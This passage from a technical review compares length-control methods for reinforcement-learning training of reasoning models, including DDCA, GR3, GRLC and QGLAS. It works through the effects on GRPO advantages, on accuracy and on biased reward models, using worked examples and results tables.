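DDCA cut the average length by 19% without reducing accuracy. The linear penalty saved about as many tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. On a second model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, DDCA cut tokens by 26%, and average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 72.2%.

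Peng and colleagues' explanation for the linear penalty's failure is less convincing than their results. They argue that wrong responses, which receive zero reward, lower the group mean and so distort the comparison of lengths. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, with 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.1 per thousand tokens. The correct responses receive 0.6 and 0.4, and the group mean is 0.125. The penalty halves their average lead over the mean, from 0.75 to 0.375. However, GRPO, which they used for the linear penalty, normally divides this lead by the standard deviation of the rewards. The incentive to be correct then barely changes, with an average advantage of 1.69 for the two correct responses, compared with 1.73 without a penalty.

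They also argue that a fixed penalty is too weak on easy problems, but in their results it was far too strong, cutting GSM8K responses by 78%. A more likely cause of the collapse seems to be that when every response in a group is correct, only length separates the rewards, and GRPO magnifies even small differences.

### How far a verifier protects accuracy

Arora and Zanette's formula has a similar weakness on easy problems. As a model becomes confident, its correct responses to an easy problem become nearly equal in length, so $s$ is close to zero and a few extra tokens can incur much of the penalty. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with this type of penalty for 800 steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 41.3%, about the same as with ordinary GRPO, but its accuracy on the easier MATH500 was 60.5%, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO. When asked to rotate the complex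 number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the trained model wrote a single garbled line of reasoning and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

The damage can also reach tasks outside the training data. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics for 100 steps with a penalty on correct responses only, and the model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME held up. The paper then tested the model on counting the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word. The original model was right 94% of the time, usually by checking every word, while the trained model was right 84% of the time. In half of its failures, the trained model had judged whole paragraphs at a time and found no errors. Prompting it to work step by step restored the word-by-word check.

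This result comes from one task with 100 attempts per model. The write-up does not report how a model trained without the penalty performed on this task, so the mathematics training itself could have caused some of the drop. Still, the verifier could only protect accuracy on the problems it checked, so a shortcut that is safe in mathematics may cause errors in proofreading.

Newer variants apply the penalty more selectively. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares each correct response with a shorter correct one from the same group. It penalizes only the tokens past the shorter response's length where the model was uncertain what to write next.

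*DLER* (2025) takes almost the opposite approach, giving zero reward to any response that exceeds a fixed limit. It attributes the accuracy losses in earlier studies to the training algorithm rather than the penalty. In tests by Li and colleagues, its 7-billion-parameter model used 1,650 tokens on MATH500, down from the starting model's 3,994, and accuracy rose from 92.1% to 93.2%. On the 2024 AIME it used a quarter of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 52.4% to 49.5%. A single limit for every problem seems to suit easy problems better than hard ones.

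The length reward may not be the only cause of shorter reasoning. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that many of these models train with a much shorter maximum length than before, which can make them brief under any reward. Isolating the length reward's effect therefore requires a comparison run with the same maximum length and no length reward.

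### Why graded rewards have no such boundary

A reward model gives each response a different score, and no score marks where a response is good enough for brevity to matter. The differences within a group can also be small. For example, four responses to an open-ended prompt earn 0.70, 0.68, 0.62 and 0.60, and the developer adds a 0.20 bonus to the last two because they are shorter.

| Response | Reward | Difference from mean of 0.65 | Reward with bonus | Difference from mean of 0.75 |
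|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| Second | 0.68 | +0.03 | 0.68 | −0.07 |
| Third, shorter | 0.62 | −0.03 | 0.82 | +0.07 |
| Fourth, shorter | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.80 | +0.05 |

The sign of every advantage reverses, so training now makes the two best responses less likely and the two worst more likely. The rewards of the two best responses did not change, but the bonus raised the group mean above them.

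With a verifier, the rewards might be 1, 1, 0 and 0. Adding the same bonus to the two wrong answers makes the rewards 1, 1, 0.20 and 0.20, with a mean of 0.60, so no advantage changes sign. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are exactly what they were without the bonus, 1, 1, −1 and −1. Any bonus above 0.06 reverses at least two signs in the graded group, but it would have to exceed 1 to reverse any in the binary group.

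Li and colleagues tried rewarding brevity only in responses that a reward model scored above a cutoff. Every cutoff they tried led to lower reward than ordinary GRPO, and responses became shorter than the starting model's. A cutoff is also hard to justify in principle, since scores on different prompts are not comparable.

Penalties that ignore these problems can undo the benefit of training. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), training with a rubric reward raised a model's score on the CL-bench benchmark from 22.8 to 24.6. The same training with a penalty on reasoning longer than 8,000 tokens lowered the score from 22.8 to 20.91.

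### Adding a length term within each group

NVIDIA's method for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, group relative length control (GRLC), still adds a length term to the reward but compares each response's length only with those of other responses to the same prompt. The shortest response in a group gets a weight of 1, the longest gets 0, and the rest fall in between. GRLC subtracts the average weight, multiplies by 0.5 and adds the result to the quality score. It does this separately for the reasoning and the final answer. The response with the shortest reasoning gets a further 0.5 if its quality score is in the top fifth of the group, and the same rule applies to the response with the shortest answer.

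The extra bonus protects quality better than the basic adjustment does. NVIDIA's judge scores responses from 1 to 5. Under the basic adjustment, a response with both the shortest reasoning and the shortest answer gains one point over a response with the longest of each, even if its quality is poor. It can then outrank a response that the judge scored 0.9 points higher.

NVIDIA reports that GRLC made responses 30% less verbose without loss of accuracy, but gives no comparison run. Most of the length growth GRLC was meant to stop was in the reasoning, which the judge never received. A judge's preference for long text can't have caused that growth, so a judge with no length bias would not have prevented it.

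### Multiplying the reward by a length factor

Li and colleagues developed group relative reward rescaling (GR3), which multiplies the reward instead of adding to it:

$$\hat R_i = \frac{R_i}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

Here $R_i$ is the original reward, which must not be negative, $\ell_i$ is the response's length and $\bar\ell$ is the average length in the group. The higher a response's reward, the more it gains from being short, and a response with zero reward gains nothing. If the rewards are 0 and 1, GR3 is equivalent to a length penalty on correct responses only. Dividing by the average length also avoids the problem with nearly equal lengths, since the average does not shrink towards zero when a model becomes confident.

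To choose $\alpha$, the developer considers a hypothetical response with the group's highest reward and average length, and checks whether its adjusted reward is at least the group mean. GR3 uses the largest $\alpha$ that passes this check in about 99.9% of groups. The check doesn't guarantee an adjusted reward of at least the group mean for a top response that is longer than average, or for the second-best response.

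The table gives results for 7-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, with average tokens in brackets.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4% (13,213) | 57.1% (11,079) | 60.1% (7,923) |
| MATH500 | 92.1% (3,994) | 92.1% (5,006) | 94.0% (1,764) |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.7% (11,496) | 42.4% (10,956) | 41.6% (7,504) |
| Arena-Hard | 77.2% (1,171) | 90.6% (2,343) | 92.8% (1,178) |

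The first three benchmarks have checkable answers, and training for them used a verifier. GR3 gave shorter and more accurate answers than GRPO on mathematics, but was slightly less accurate on code. For Arena-Hard, the reward came from Skywork-Llama-8B, and GR3 kept the whole gain in score with almost no growth in length. The Arena-Hard scores here are not adjusted for length, so a judge that favored long answers would have helped GRPO.

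### Letting quality set the direction

In September 2026, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, proposed a stricter rule, that length should never change whether training encourages or discourages a response. Their method, QGLAS, first calculates the advantages $A_i$ from quality alone. It then adds a bonus to some of them:

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda\,h_i, \qquad h_i = \begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{c}\min\Big(\dfrac{L-\ell_i}{L},\,c\Big) & \text{if } A_i>0 \text{ and } \ell_i<L\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

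$L$ is the average length of the responses with positive advantages, and $c$ is 0.5, so a response gets the full bonus if its length is at most half of $L$. A response whose reward is below the mean never gets a bonus, and no response gets a penalty, so no advantage can change sign.

The strength $\lambda$ differs from group to group. In the main experiments, which don't divide advantages by the standard deviation, it is approximately

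$$\lambda = 0.6\,s_{\text{all}} - 0.3\,s_+$$

where $s_{\text{all}}$ is the gap between the group's best reward and its 25th percentile, and $s_+$ is the gap between the best and worst rewards among the responses above the mean. Brevity therefore counts for more when the good responses are almost equally good.

To compare the methods on the earlier example, suppose the four responses have 600, 400, 200 and 200 tokens. The average length of the two above the mean is 500 tokens. The second response is 20% shorter than that, so its $h$ is 0.4. With $s_{\text{all}}$ at 0.085 and $s_+$ at 0.02, $\lambda$ is 0.045 and the bonus is 0.018.

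| Reward | Length | Advantage from quality alone | GR3, α = 0.3 | QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 600 | +0.050 | −0.040 | +0.050 |
| 0.68 | 400 | +0.030 | +0.004 | +0.048 |
| 0.62 | 200 | −0.030 | +0.027 | −0.030 |
| 0.60 | 200 | −0.050 | +0.010 | −0.050 |

GR3 reverses three of the four signs. QGLAS brings the second response almost level with the first and leaves the two worst alone.

### Do the reversals matter?

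Weng and colleagues measured how often such reversals occur by applying GR3, with $\alpha$ at 0.3, to stored groups of responses. They used graded rewards from a reward model, a judge with a rubric and a judge without one, then converted the same rewards to zeros and ones in four ways and repeated the calculation. On average, 11.73% of advantages changed sign under graded rewards (5.08% for the reward model alone), compared with 0.30% under binary ones. Since only the form of the reward changed, the comparison isolates the effect of grading, but it does not reproduce training with a verifier.

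The training experiments used 13,000 open-ended prompts and the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model. Each method was tuned to shorten responses by about the same amount relative to training on quality alone. "Quality kept" is the share of quality-only training's average gain over the starting model that remained with length control.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, reduction in length | Qwen3-4B, quality kept | GLM-4.7-Flash, reduction in length | GLM-4.7-Flash, quality kept |
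|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR3 | 32.9% | 75.5% | 33.6% | 70.2% |
| GRLC | 31.6% | 74.9% | 31.5% | 68.3% |
| QGLAS | 32.4% | 102.0% | 31.9% | 98.4% |

QGLAS beat both baselines in each of three repeated Qwen runs. Its 2% advantage over training on quality alone is well within the variation between runs. Stronger settings reduced quality, and at a 46% reduction in length, QGLAS kept only 74.1% of the gain.

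Sign reversals explain only part of GR3's loss of quality. When Weng and colleagues retrained with GR3 and blocked or corrected every reversed advantage, the share of quality it kept rose from 75.5% to between 80.0% and 86.8%. A version of QGLAS with a fixed $\lambda$ kept only 82.0% even though no sign could reverse, so adapting the bonus to each group also matters.

The comparison may be unfair to GR3. In their chat experiments, Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.00133, less than a hundredth of the value that Weng and colleagues used in the comparison. At that setting, GR3 would reverse none of the signs in the example above. Such a small $\alpha$ can still shorten responses when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Weng and colleagues switched that division off, which is probably why they needed a larger $\alpha$. They also tried GR3 with $\alpha$ at 0.1, where it kept 94.1% of the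 gain but shortened responses by only 17.3%. Neither study compares GR3 with QGLAS under the original GRPO settings.

### What the quality scores rest on

GPT-4.1 judges two of the three benchmarks in these results, the hard user requests and creative writing from the second version of Arena-Hard. Creative writing dominates the average because training on quality alone raised Qwen3-4B's creative-writing score from 16.5 to 48.2, but its hard-request score only from 15.6 to 21.0. QGLAS raised the hard-request score to 20.4, so it kept about 88% of the gain on hard requests, not 102%.

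A second judge ranked the four training methods in the same order. After controlling for length, QGLAS was still ahead of GR3 and GRLC, but not clearly better than training on quality alone. These checks make it less likely that one judge's preferences produced the result. They can't show that the shorter responses kept every fact or warning a reader needed, and no human readers took part. The token counts also include reasoning, so the final answers may have shrunk by more than 30% or by less.

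The third benchmark, IFBench, uses a program to score whether a response follows precise instructions. Training on quality alone lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 29.2 to 26.9 and GLM-4.7-Flash's from 53.0 to 40.1. QGLAS lowered each by about another point. When Weng and colleagues replaced the reward model with a judge, with or without a rubric, Qwen3-4B's score rose to about 33, and QGLAS preserved nearly all of that gain. The reward model therefore caused most of the earlier loss, which QGLAS also preserved.

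### Length control does not repair a biased reward

In QGLAS, the quality reward determines which responses training encourages, so any length bias in that reward remains. For example, the four answers to "What is 15% of 80?" scored 1.1 (short correct), 2.4 (long correct), 0.6 (short wrong) and 1.9 (long wrong), with a mean of 1.5. Both long answers are above the mean, so training encourages them, including the wrong one. The short correct answer is below the mean and gets no bonus for brevity. QGLAS would shorten a policy's responses only by choosing among those that already score above the mean under the biased reward.

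A reward model that penalizes wordiness causes the opposite problem. If padding lowered the score by 1.3 points, the long correct answer would fall below the mean and the short wrong one would rise above it, and QGLAS would preserve both mistakes. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and treat a badly specified quality reward as a separate problem. They did not test QGLAS with a length-corrected reward model.

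Shortening responses does not necessarily improve them when the reward is at fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied training on rubrics, where a policy can earn more reward by writing longer responses that cover more criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues also found. One version of the training made medical responses 42% shorter but no more appropriate. Replacing the rubric's separate criteria with a more structured grading protocol did make them more appropriate. In blind comparisons with the same 2,048-token limit, the policy trained with this protocol won 83% of the decided pairs in medicine and 79% in science.
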